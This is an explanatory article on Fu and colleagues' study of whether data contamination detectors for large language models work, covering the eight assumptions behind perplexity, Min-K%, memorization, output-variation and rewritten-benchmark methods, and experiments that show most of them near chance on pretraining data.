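# Does data contamination detection work for large language models? Fu et al.'s test of the assumptions behind the detectors

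## What data contamination is and what the paper asked

Data contamination is overlap between a language model's training data and the data used to test it. Developers train large language models (LLMs) on very large collections of text, much of it from the web, and test them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are also on the web, so their questions and answers can end up in the training text. A high score may then come from that exposure rather than from the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

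Researchers have proposed many ways to detect contamination. Each assumes something, either about which texts count as the same or about how training on a text changes a model's behavior. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025) collected these assumptions from the literature and tested some of them.

### Why a contaminated score misleads

A benchmark score is useful because it is supposed to predict how well a model will do on problems outside the benchmark. The MATH benchmark, for example, has 5,000 competition mathematics problems in its test set. A model that trained on those problems and their solutions can score well on them without doing any better on other problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares this to giving students the questions and answers before an exam.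 The students may not memorize everything, but they will do better than students who never got them.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately contaminated small models by training them from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about the same as clean models, which were trained without the test set. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. The team then tested the models on two altered versions of the problems, one reworded with the same numbers and the other with only the numbers changed. On both versions, scores fell back to the level of the clean models, which was close to zero. The contaminated models had learned particular strings of text but no usable mathematics. The models were tiny, with at most 344 million parameters (the adjustable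 numbers inside a model), and larger models can benefit more from leaked questions.

Exposure can also give a model facts that it could hardly work out. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from public code repositories, and some of its automatic checks require details missing from the task description. One requires a parameter named "edit_only", which the description does not explicitly specify. When OpenAI ran its model GPT-5.2 on this task, the model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

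### Why outsiders usually have to infer it

The obvious way to check whether a test question was in a model's training data is to search that data, but outsiders rarely can. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, looked at 30 models and found usable information for nine. Four had openly licensed training data, and the developers of the other five had published overlap statistics along with their method.

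Disclosure has not obviously improved since. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found that training data "continues to be opaque". The average score across all indicators fell by 17 points in a year, to 41. Making models free to download does not help much either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source AI requires. California and the European Union do require disclosure, but their laws require summaries of what a training dataset contains, as Orr explains in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026). A summary can list public code repositories as a source without showing whether a particular test question was among the files.

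The remaining evidence is the model's behavior, which OpenAI used in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. For every task, GPT-5 questioned OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns. It changed its approach as it went, trying to draw out details of the task that it had not given them. Each of the three models reproduced the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks, and OpenAI concluded that all three had trained on at least part of the benchmark.

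Evidence like this is much stronger when it is positive, because a model may have trained on a question and still fail to reproduce it. Similarly, Li and Flanigan (2023) point out in *Task Contamination* that a direct search of the training data can miss a test item because of a difference in formatting, so an empty result does not prove that the data is clean.

### When a text counts as seen

Any verdict on contamination needs a rule for when two texts are the same. Fu and colleagues write this rule as a function b(x, x′). It takes two instances, meaning two single texts or test items, and returns 1 (true) if they count as the same and 0 (false) if they do not. Let M be a language model and D_M its training set. The definition of contamination for one instance x is then:

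f(M, x) = 1 if D_M contains at least one x′ for which b(x, x′) = 1

f(M, x) = 0 otherwise

An instance x is "seen" if f(M, x) = 1 and "unseen" if f(M, x) = 0. These labels describe whether x was in the training set, not what the model retained. A text that appeared once among trillions of words is seen even if the model retained nothing from it. A detector tries to determine the value of f, usually without access to D_M.

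The same function gives the status of a whole dataset D, such as a benchmark. D is fully seen if f(M, x) = 1 for every instance x in D, clean if f(M, x) = 0 for every x, and partly seen otherwise.

The definition depends on b but does not specify it. A question from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic, shows how much the choice of b matters. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the task is to work out how much she earns daily. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, print this question beside a paraphrase. The original begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", which the paraphrase changes to "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day", and the rest is reworded in the same way.

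Suppose the training set contains the paraphrase but not the original. If b requires identical text, the original is unseen. A common looser rule treats two texts as the same when they share a long enough run of consecutive words, such as ten. The original is still unseen under this rule, because the two versions share at most four words in a row (for example, "muffins for her friends"). If b only requires that the two texts pose the same problem, the original is seen.

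A rule based on wording can also err in the other direction. If the 16 eggs become 18, the answer changes to $22, but nearly all the wording stays the same, so the ten-word rule counts the two questions as one. Exposure to the same wording with different numbers did not help Schaeffer and colleagues' small models.

Paraphrases matter a great deal for larger models. Llama 2 13B originally scored 28.7% on GSM8K. After Yang and colleagues trained it further on paraphrases of the test questions, it scored 95.3% on the original questions. Training on the original questions instead brought the score to 100%. Under a strict b, the benchmark would have counted as clean for the model trained on paraphrases, even though its score had more than tripled.

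The choice of b also affects how much of a benchmark counts as seen in real training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3, including all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the much larger pretraining text. They looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items whose solution is enough to solve a test item, even if the wording is different. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder set from programming competitions. If b is semantic duplication, MBPP is fully seen and CodeForces is at least partly seen. They then applied the filters that several AI developers use to clean their training data, most of which compare wording. No single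 filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

Spiesberger and colleagues' work also raises a difficulty for the category of partly seen datasets. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on each half. An instance can therefore be unseen under any reasonable b and still have an inflated score because the model saw other instances from the same dataset. Scoring the model only on the unseen instances does not necessarily remove the inflation.

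### Direct, indirect and task contamination

Contamination is direct when the test instance itself is in the training set. It is indirect when the training set contains only something derived from the instance, such as a paraphrase, a translation or a summary. The distinction depends on b, since a rule that treats Janet's paraphrase as the same text makes that case direct. Most detectors look for the original wording, so a paraphrase usually counts as indirect.

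Indirect contamination can happen without anyone intending it. Some developers train models on conversations with users, and users paste in benchmark questions. Developers also train models on text written by other models, which may repeat or rephrase those models' own training data. In CodeAlpaca, a training set of programming exercises generated by GPT-3.5, Yang and colleagues found rephrased versions of 12.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark.

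Li and Flanigan introduced the broader notion of task contamination, which occurs when the training set contains examples of the same task as the benchmark, whether or not they come from the benchmark itself. If a model trained on thousands of arithmetic word problems but none from GSM8K, the task is contaminated even though the benchmark is not. Training on a benchmark's questions and answers always contaminates the task too, because they are examples of it.

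Whether this is a fault depends on what someone uses the score to claim. Li and Flanigan studied "zero-shot" and "few-shot" results, which researchers present as performance on a task when the model has seen no examples of it, or only a handful. They tested 12 models on 16 classification datasets, some older than a given model's training data and some newer. Models were significantly more likely to beat a trivial baseline that always guesses the most common answer on the older datasets. The team removed tasks known to be hard for LLMs and checked that the newer ones were no harder for a conventional model, which makes difficulty an unlikely explanation.

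Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish such preparation from data contamination because they do not regard it as malpractice. They show that it still distorts comparisons between models, because one developer may have prepared its model for the task more than another.

### Membership inference, perplexity and AUC

A membership inference attack (MIA) is a method that guesses from a model's behavior whether a given instance was in its training data. The name comes from privacy research, where the "attacker" wants to learn whether a person's record was in a dataset. In the notation above, an MIA estimates f(M, x) without looking at D_M. It computes a score for x from the model's output and compares the score with a threshold.

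The simplest score is perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. A language model works through a text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives each possible next token a probability. For a text x of N tokens, perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/N) × [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂) + … + log P(x_N)] )

where P(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came at position i, given the tokens before it. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Training pushes up the probability of the training texts, so a seen text should tend to have a lower perplexity than a comparable unseen one.

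The tendency may be weak. A text full of stock phrases is easy to predict whether or not the model trained on it, and a list of serial numbers is hard to predict even after some exposure. The usual measure of how well a detector's scores order seen and unseen texts is AUC ("area under the curve"). Google's *Classification*, a teaching page that Fu and colleagues cite, defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Here, that is the probability that a seen text has lower perplexity than an unseen one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%, and a perfect ordering would give 100%.

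Suppose three seen texts have perplexities of 5, 9 and 14, and three unseen texts have perplexities of 7, 12 and 20. Pairing each seen text with each unseen text gives nine pairs. A pair is in the correct order when the seen text has the lower perplexity.

| | Unseen: 7 | Unseen: 12 | Unseen: 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seen: 5** | correct | correct | correct |
| **Seen: 9** | wrong | correct | correct |
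| **Seen: 14** | wrong | wrong | correct |

Six of the nine pairs are correct, so the AUC is 6/9, or 67%. That is better than guessing, but it would be weak evidence for an accusation. With a threshold of 10, the detector correctly flags the texts at 5 and 9, wrongly flags the unseen text at 7, and misses the seen text at 14. Lowering the threshold to 6 removes the false alarm, but the detector then catches only one of the three seen texts. AUC does not depend on the threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but calculating it requires knowing which texts the model trained on.

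### The paper and its question

Yujuan Fu, Özlem Uzuner, Meliha Yetisgen and Fei Xia posted the first version of their study, which reviewed 47 papers, in October 2024. They revised it in March and May 2025, by which time it reviewed 50. It was published in the Findings of NAACL 2025, a peer-reviewed volume of the North American computational linguistics conference.

Fu and colleagues asked whether the assumptions behind contamination detectors hold across different models and kinds of data. They distinguish these assumptions from requirements, which are what a detector needs to run, such as access to the training data. An assumption must be true of the models and data for the detector's results to be correct, so a detector whose requirements are all met can still give wrong answers if its assumption is false.

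Fu et al. first reviewed the 50 papers, sorted the assumptions into eight categories and checked whether anyone had tested them rigorously. They then tested three of the eight themselves, using models with public training data so that they knew the true value of f(M, x) for every text. These tests concern direct contamination of single instances, so they are tests of membership inference. Fu et al. covered indirect and task contamination only in the review.

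## What the literature review found: eight assumptions

Fu and colleagues collected papers in three rounds. They started with four existing surveys and the papers from a 2024 workshop on data contamination. They then added the relevant papers that these cited, and finally the relevant papers that those additions cited, which brought the total to 81. They kept the 50 that proposed or evaluated a way of detecting contamination in text datasets and language models. Following citations backwards tends to miss very recent work, and they acknowledge that they may have overlooked relevant studies.

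For each kind of detector, Fu and colleagues recorded the requirements (numbered R1 to R7) and the assumption (numbered A1 to A8). Some inventors of detectors state their assumption, and where they don't, Fu and colleagues inferred it from how the detector works. They wrote each assumption as a condition that should hold for seen texts or datasets and fail for unseen ones. The detector therefore misses a seen text that doesn't meet the condition and raises a false alarm on an unseen text that does.

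### Comparison with the training data

The most direct detectors search the training set D_M for the test item. Some look for exact copies, some allow small differences, and some use another language model to check whether two texts match. They need no assumptions about how the tested model behaves, because a match under the chosen rule b is contamination by definition. But they require the developer to disclose what is in D_M (R1) and the data to be accessible (R2). Privacy law or dead links can prevent access.

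In October 2024 Fu and colleagues checked the top ten models on a public leaderboard, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. None met R1, although some developers gave the date their data collection ended.

Developers now publish more about their training data, but not enough for a direct search. The European Union began to enforce its rule on training-data summaries on August 2, 2026. In early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. The lab gave OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and gave the Swiss AI Initiative's summary for Apertus an A and an A+. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) explains what the weaker summaries lack. Most providers named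 well-known datasets such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not the version they used. None named the websites they had crawled themselves.

### Detectors that use probabilities

If the training data is unavailable but the model's token probabilities are available, a detector can look for signs that the model predicts a text unusually well. In the conditions below, P_M(x) is the probability that model M assigns to text x. In practice, detectors average over tokens so that long texts don't score lower just because of their length.

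**A1: absolute probability.** There is a threshold ξ that separates seen texts from unseen ones:

P_M(x) ≥ ξ if f(M, x) = 1

P_M(x) < ξ if f(M, x) = 0

A perplexity threshold is the plainest use of A1. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a refinement called Min-K% Prob, which ignores most of the text and scores only its least likely tokens. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while a seen text contains fewer. If E is the number of tokens in the least likely K%, the score is

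Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × [sum of log P(xᵢ) over those E tokens]

where P(xᵢ) is again the probability of a token given the tokens before it. Shi and colleagues set K to 20. For a text of ten tokens, the score therefore depends on two of them. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.04, the score is about −3.9. If they are 0.1 and 0.2, it is about −2.0, and the text looks more like training data.

To test the method, Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA, a benchmark of 394 Wikipedia event pages from before 2017, which they assumed the models had seen, and 394 from 2023 or later, which the models could not have seen. Min-K% reached an average AUC of 72%, against 67% for perplexity. However, the two groups differ in date as well as exposure, and recent events may be harder to predict simply because they are new. *Gap-K%* (2026), which introduces another detector based on token probabilities, still reports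 results on WikiMIA.

A1 fails when a text is predictable for some other reason. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), researchers had GPT-2 generate 200,000 samples and inspected some of those with the lowest perplexity. With the simplest way of generating text, only 9 of 100 inspected samples were memorized. Many of the others repeated a phrase such as "I love you" over and over. Min-K% has a similar weakness. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that it tends to flag unseen text made up of common words. Fu and colleagues also cite *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), in which Duan, Suri and colleagues found that both perplexity and Min-K% performed close to guessing on most parts of the Pile, a public collection of training data.

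**A2: probability compared with a similar text.** Instead of one threshold for all texts, a detector can compare x with a close variant x′ that the model has not seen. This requires a way to generate such a variant (R3). A2 then holds that

P_M(x) ≫ P_M(x′) if f(M, x) = 1

and that there is no such gap if x is unseen. The sign ≫ means "much greater than", and each detector has to decide how much is enough.

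In *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) generated up to 100 "neighbours" of each text by swapping one word for another that fits the context. They subtracted the neighbours' average loss from the original text's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. If the difference was far enough below zero, they classified the text as seen. On a GPT-2 model they fine-tuned on news summaries, the method caught 8.3% of the training texts, compared with 3.5% for a plain loss threshold, when each wrongly flagged 1% of unseen texts.

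The weak point is the assumption that a model would give a text and its neighbours equal probability if it had been trained on neither. Practically any model will give "once upon a time" a higher probability than "once upon a period". Fu and colleagues object more generally that the difference in probability may exist only because the replacement word is rare.

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, changed the order of a benchmark's questions but not their wording. Benchmarks usually circulate as files with a fixed order. A model that trained on the file may have learned that order, whereas a clean model should not assign it a higher probability than any other order. Oren and colleagues shuffled the examples within a dataset, not the sentences within an instance as Fu and colleagues describe, so their result applies to the dataset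 as a whole.

The basic version computes the log probability of the whole file in its published order and in m random orders. If c of the random orders score higher than the published one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(m + 1). With 99 shuffles, none of them better, p is 0.01, meaning that a clean model would produce so extreme a result about once in a hundred tries. Very small p-values would take an enormous number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also devised a cheaper version. They cut the file into consecutive blocks (50 in their main experiment), and for each block i compute

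sᵢ = log P(block in published order) − average log P(block in shuffled orders)

A standard t-test then checks whether the average sᵢ is above zero. This version detected all seven test sets that the team put into a 1.4-billion-parameter model's training data ten or more times, but none of the three that appeared once.

Unlike the other detectors here, this one comes with a mathematical limit on false alarms. The limit holds only if the dataset is exchangeable, meaning that every order of its examples was equally likely to begin with. A file whose questions are numbered in sequence is not exchangeable, and even a clean model will assign a higher probability to the questions in numerical order. Oren and colleagues ran into this problem with MMLU, a collection of 57 multiple-choice tests. On 14 of them, the detector flagged GPT-2 or BioMedLM, although neither could have been trained on the questions,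 because GPT-2 is older than MMLU and BioMedLM was trained only on biomedical papers.

**A3: probability compared with another model.** The comparison can also keep the text and change the model. The requirement is a reference model M′ that has not seen x (R4). If M has seen it,

P_M(x) ≫ P_M′(x)

and otherwise there is no such gap. A text that is easy for everyone, such as a repeated phrase, should be easy for M′ too and drop out. The GPT-2 study used smaller versions of GPT-2 as references. It also used zlib, an ordinary compression program, since a file that compresses well is predictable in much the same sense. When the team compared perplexity with zlib's result, 59 of 100 inspected samples were memorized, up from 9 with perplexity alone.

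A good reference model is hard to find because it should have trained on the same kind of text as M but not on the same texts. Duan and colleagues note that developers tend to collect whatever is available on the web, so their datasets overlap. Mattern and colleagues tested reference models whose training data matched M's to different degrees. With a reference model trained on other summaries from the same news collection and categories, they caught 18.9% of the training texts at a 1% false-alarm rate. With reference models trained on other news categories or another news dataset, they caught less than 5%, which is worse than their word-swap method did.

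Better reference models improve membership inference, but only to a limited extent. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and Shumailov (2025) trained many reference models on the same web collection as their target models. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 70% in practical settings. An outsider auditing a commercial model has neither the data nor the budget to train such reference models.

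### Detectors that use the model's output

Many commercial services return only text, so another group of detectors examines what the model writes.

**A4: verbatim memorization.** Split x into a beginning x_p and an ending x_s, and give the model the beginning. Let M_g(x_p) be what the model writes when it always picks the most likely next token, a procedure called greedy decoding. A4 holds that

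M_g(x_p) = x_s if f(M, x) = 1

M_g(x_p) ≠ x_s if f(M, x) = 0

A model that has trained on the question about Janet's ducks should therefore be able to complete it word for word from the first sentence. Some researchers instead quiz the model by showing it the original passage among paraphrases and asking it to pick the original. A model can pick correctly by luck, so the quiz is weak evidence about a single text and more useful for whole datasets.

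Models cannot recite most of their training data. Fu and colleagues cite several studies in which models recalled text verbatim only after repeated exposure to it, and in which larger models and longer prompts made recall more likely. According to Oren and colleagues, earlier work found that memorization tests start to work when the training data contains about 10 to 30 copies of a text. These tests will therefore usually miss a benchmark question that appears only once.

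**A5: key information.** This assumption asks for less than full recall. The requirement is that x can be split into a context x_c and a short key x_k, such as a name or a date (R5). If S measures the similarity of two texts and τ is a threshold, then

S(M(x_c), x_k) ≥ τ if f(M, x) = 1

S(M(x_c), x_k) < τ if f(M, x) = 0

Researchers have blanked out character names in passages from novels, column names in database exercises and parts of benchmark questions, then asked models to fill them in.

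Fu and colleagues found no study that tests A5 rigorously, but it could fail because the result depends heavily on which word the researcher hides. If the hidden word in "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" is "eggs", any competent model will supply it, even if it has never seen the question. Correctly supplying "16" is much better evidence that the model has seen the question, though a model that has seen it may still get the number wrong.

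**A6: low variation.** Language models normally choose among likely tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A6 holds that the answers vary less when the model has seen the text:

Var(M(x_p)) < ξ if f(M, x) = 1

Var(M(x_p)) ≥ ξ if f(M, x) = 0

where Var measures how much the answers to the prompt x_p differ from one another.

The main example is CDD (Contamination Detection via output Distribution), from *Generalization or Memorization* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). CDD collects one greedy answer and 50 random ones, then counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn each random answer into the greedy one. The "peakedness" is the share of random answers that need changes amounting to at most 5% of the length of the longest answer. CDD reports a leak if the peakedness is above 0.01. A single near-copy of the greedy answer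 among the 50 random ones is enough, because it gives a peakedness of 0.02.

Dong and colleagues evaluated CDD on models they had fine-tuned on the coding benchmark HumanEval or the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K. CDD's AUC was 76% for code and 85% for arithmetic, higher than that of perplexity or Min-K%. These tasks suit the method because a clean model has many ways to write a program or explain a calculation. In a multiple-choice test, the whole answer may be one letter. A model that assigns "B" a high probability will write "B" nearly every time, whether or not it has seen the question, so CDD will report a leak in either case. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) found that CDD can also miss real contamination in small models that learned from the leaked items without memorizing them.

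**A7: recall from a dataset's description.** Here the prompt x_m contains no part of any test item. It gives only facts about the dataset D, such as its name, its format and which split to reproduce (R6). If the model has seen D, it should write something very close to a real item:

S(M(x_m), x) ≥ τ for at least one x in D, if D is seen

S(M(x_m), x) < τ for every x in D, if D is unseen

Sainz and colleagues used such prompts in 2023 to show that OpenAI's models had memorized many items from widely used benchmarks. The method misses contamination when the model has memorized the items but does not associate them with the dataset's name, for instance because they came from a web page that never mentions the benchmark. Fu and colleagues cite Dekoninck and colleagues (2024) for this objection.

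### Detectors that use a drop in score

**A8: changed questions.** The last assumption concerns the benchmark score itself. Someone alters every item in D to create a similar dataset D′ that the model has not seen (R7). Let Eval(M, D) be the model's score on D. Then

Eval(M, D) ≫ Eval(M, D′) if D is seen

and there is no such gap if D is unseen. Researchers have changed the numbers in mathematics problems and reordered the options in multiple-choice questions. Schaeffer and colleagues' contaminated small models behaved as A8 predicts, since their scores collapsed on altered versions of MATH.

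Making D′ equally hard is difficult. Dong and colleagues rewrote HumanEval by changing the function headers and example tests and translating the task descriptions into German, French and Chinese. The newer of two ChatGPT versions solved 72% of the original tasks and 47% of the rewritten ones. They count the drop as evidence of contamination, but some of it may come from reading the tasks in other languages. Even changing only the numbers in a task could lower a clean model's score if the new numbers are unusual. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which models did better on arithmetic with numbers that were frequent in their training data.

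Detectors that rely on A8 can also miss contamination. Training on paraphrases of GSM8K helped Yang and colleagues' Llama 2 model almost as much as training on the original questions, so rewording a leaked benchmark may hardly lower a contaminated model's score.

### What might still catch indirect contamination

Fu and colleagues cite two studies in which many of the probability-based detectors were ineffective against indirect contamination. They name three approaches that may still work.

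Another language model can compare test items with the training data and recognize paraphrases, but this again requires the data. CDD may work because it compares the model's answers with one another, not with the official solution. Dong and colleagues chose this design deliberately and report that it still worked when the leaked items were reworded and had different solutions. The remaining approach is to trace where a dataset has been. For example, Balloccu and colleagues reviewed which benchmarks researchers had run through OpenAI's services, since OpenAI trains on some user conversations. Such a review shows that a company could have trained on a benchmark, but not that it did.

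### Six of eight

Fu and colleagues conclude that six of the eight assumptions "can often be invalid under certain conditions". They base this count on earlier critiques and their own tests.

| Assumption | Requirement | Fu and colleagues count earlier evidence against it | They tested it themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: absolute probability | none | yes | yes |
| A2: similar text | R3 | yes | no |
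| A3: another model | R4 | yes | no |
| A4: verbatim memorization | none | no | yes |
| A5: key information | R5 | no | no |
| A6: low variation | none | no | yes |
| A7: dataset description | R6 | yes | no |
| A8: changed questions | R7 | no | no |

They chose A4 and A6 because nobody had verified them and neither has a special requirement that could complicate the result. They added A1 to see whether their findings agreed with earlier work. They did not test A5 and A8 because the results would depend heavily on how a researcher hides the key or alters the questions.

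Fu and colleagues call A4 unverified, but they cite studies showing that verbatim recall usually takes repeated exposure. Those studies contradict A4 as written, so it would be fairer to say that earlier work had faulted five assumptions.

The evidence is also uneven. The paper's table lists five critical studies each for A1 and A3 but only one for A7. For A2, the failures that Fu and colleagues describe come from word swaps and similar edits to single texts. Their only objection to Oren and colleagues' order-shuffling test is that exchangeability may not hold for coding and reasoning tasks. Concluding from "A2 is invalid" that this test does not work would go beyond the evidence.

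The review counts an assumption among the six if it fails in at least one setting, however rare. This gives good reason to distrust a detector whose assumption nobody has checked for the model and data at hand. It doesn't show that failures are frequent, because a collection of counterexamples doesn't provide an error rate. Measuring that rate requires running the detectors on texts whose contamination status is already known.

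## Tests on models whose training data is known

Fu and colleagues ran their tests of A1, A4 and A6 on texts from two stages of training.

### Models, texts and measures

Fu et al. used pretraining data, the text from a model's first and by far largest training run, for two kinds of model. The seven Pythia models they used, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were trained on the Pile. For OLMo-2-7B, they used AlgebraicStack, a collection of mathematical code. For two other models, they used data from fine-tuning, the later and smaller training on selected examples. Zephyr-7B is a chat model fine-tuned on conversations from the UltraChat dataset. BioMistral-NLU-7B is a medical model that Fu and others had built earlier, fine-tuned on a collection of medical language exercises called Medical-NLU. The Pile takes up 825 GiB, while Medical-NLU takes up 3.6 GB.

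Apart from UltraChat, each dataset covers several domains, such as legal opinions or computer code, and the team picked nine at random. In each domain they drew 1,000 seen texts from the training split and 1,000 unseen texts from the test split, or the validation split if there was no test split. If a domain had fewer than 1,000 unseen texts, they used all of them, with a minimum of 100. Because both groups come from the same dataset, they should differ only in whether the model saw them in training.

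Two of the measures test A1, the assumption that seen texts have higher probability. PPL_k is the perplexity of a text's first k tokens, for k = 50, 100 and 200. Min p% is Shi and colleagues' score based on the least likely p% of tokens, for p = 5, 15 and 25.

The measure for A4, verbatim memorization, is Mem k. The model reads the real text and, at each position, ranks all possible next tokens. Mem k is the share of positions where the actual next token is among the top k. For example, if the actual next token is among the top five at eight out of ten positions, Mem 5 is 80%.

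For A6, low variation, the measure is Entropy k, which captures how undecided the model is between its k most likely next tokens. At one position it is

Entropy_k = −[P₁ log P₁ + P₂ log P₂ + … + P_k log P_k]

where P₁ to P_k are the probabilities of those tokens. The score for a text is the average over all positions. With three candidates at 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is about 0.39. With three equally likely candidates it is about 1.10. A6 predicts lower entropy for seen texts.

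Mem k and Entropy k only approximate the published methods. In a real test of verbatim memorization, the model writes a long passage unaided, and one wrong word can change everything after it. Mem k instead gives the model the correct preceding text at every token. It also accepts tokens that are not the model's top choice, because the reported values of k are 5, 15 and 25, whereas greedy decoding corresponds to k = 1. CDD, the main method based on A6, compares 50 complete answers to a question, while Entropy k samples no answers and averages over the whole text, including the question. Poor results for these two measures are therefore evidence against A4 and A6 at the level of single tokens, but only indirect evidence about the published detectors.

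### Pretraining data: close to guessing

| Model | Training stage | Average AUC of the 12 measures, by domain | Best single result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | pretraining | 49.0% to 51.8% | 52.7% (Mem 5, ArXiv papers) |
| OLMo-2-7B | pretraining | 49.0% to 53.3% | 59.2% (Mem 25, Isabelle code) |
| Zephyr-7B | fine-tuning | 55.9% | 63.6% (Min 5%) |
| BioMistral-NLU-7B | fine-tuning | 52.0% to 74.1% | 99.4% (PPL_200, RE-2012temp) |

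Fu and colleagues give no margins of error for these AUCs, but the effect of chance is easy to work out. If a detector only guesses, the standard error of its AUC on m seen and n unseen texts is

√[(m + n + 1) / (12 × m × n)]

The standard error is 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 texts in each group, and 3.0 points with 1,000 seen and 100 unseen texts. About 95% of results from guessing fall within two standard errors of 50%, which is roughly 47% to 53% in the first case and 44% to 56% in the second.

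All of Pythia-6.9B's averages fell within the narrower range. Its 108 results (12 measures in nine domains) ranged from 46.2% to 52.7%. The lowest were for film and television subtitles, where the seen texts were slightly harder to predict than the unseen ones. Model size made almost no difference. The averages ranged from 47.3% to 51.2% for the smallest Pythia model and from 48.9% to 52.1% for the largest, which has about 170 times as many parameters.

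The OLMo-2 results are less clear because the paper contains two versions. For code in Isabelle, a proof-checking language, the main table gives an average of 53.3% and a Mem 25 result of 59.2%. The appendix gives 51.6% and 54.3%, and the paper does not explain the difference. Even with only 100 unseen texts, chance would be unlikely to explain a result of 59.2%, but it could explain 54.3%. Neither result would be much use for judging a single text.

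Other teams had already found similar results on the Pile. Duan and colleagues ran five attacks on Pythia models, including Mattern and colleagues' word-swap method and a comparison with a reference model. No attack exceeded 60% in any domain except GitHub code. On a sample from the whole Pile, the comparison with a reference model gave the best result for the 12-billion-parameter model, 55.8%. According to Fu and colleagues, Maini and colleagues (2024) also got results close to random on the Pile with perplexity, Min-K% and reference models. Changing a text's spacing, letter case or individual characters to create a comparison text did not help either.

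Newer detectors have improved on this only a little. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, subtract half of the model's entropy (its uncertainty about what comes next) from its loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Under this score, an easily predicted text is more suspicious if entropy was high, whereas under A6 low entropy is itself a sign of exposure. On Duan and colleagues' Pile texts, the method reached an average AUC of 60.0%. Results of 80% to 87% on GitHub code raised that average, while those on Wikipedia, general web pages and biomedical papers stayed between 51% and 59%.

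### Fine-tuning data: some strong results

Some of the same measures worked much better on fine-tuning data. Zephyr's best result, 63.6%, is weak but too high to be chance. For BioMistral-NLU, PPL_200 ranged from 58.9% to 99.4% across the nine datasets. The top result came from RE-2012temp, where the average perplexity was 1.4 for seen texts and 3.0 for unseen texts.

Perplexity worked better when it covered more of the text. On RE-2012temp, the AUC was 62.5% for the first 50 tokens and 95.3% for the first 100. On events-BioRed, it was 50.0% for the first 100 tokens and 89.4% for the first 200. Fu and colleagues explain that each exercise begins with instructions, which the model is given during fine-tuning but not trained to predict, so perplexity is informative only when it also covers the text the model was trained to write.

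Mem 5 scored 41.4% on RE-2012temp, although perplexity separated the same texts almost perfectly. A perplexity of 1.4 corresponds to a typical probability of about 71% for the correct token, and a perplexity of 3.0 to about 33%. A token with either probability will nearly always be among the model's top five predictions, so Mem 5 probably differed little between the two groups of texts. The low score reflects a weakness of the measure and is little evidence of whether the model could recite its training texts. Entropy 5 scored 93.2% on this dataset but 43.1% on another.

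The 99.4% result suggests that the model memorized its fine-tuning examples, but Fu and colleagues do not report testing the same texts on the model before this fine-tuning. If that earlier model had scored about 50%, the separation would come from training on the texts, but if it had scored 80%, much of the separation would have existed already because the seen texts were easier. Drawing the texts from a dataset's training and test splits does not rule this out, because dataset makers do not always split at random. Mem 5's score of 41.4% is lower than guessing would usually produce, even with only 100 unseen texts, so the two groups may differ in some way besides exposure.

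Fu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning leaves a stronger signal than pretraining because its datasets and batches are much smaller (a batch is the set of texts processed between updates to the model's parameters). The number of passes through the data explains less, since Pythia was trained for about one and a half passes and BioMistral-NLU for two. Timing may also matter, because fine-tuning comes last and Hayes and Shumailov found that texts from late in a training run were easier to identify than earlier ones.

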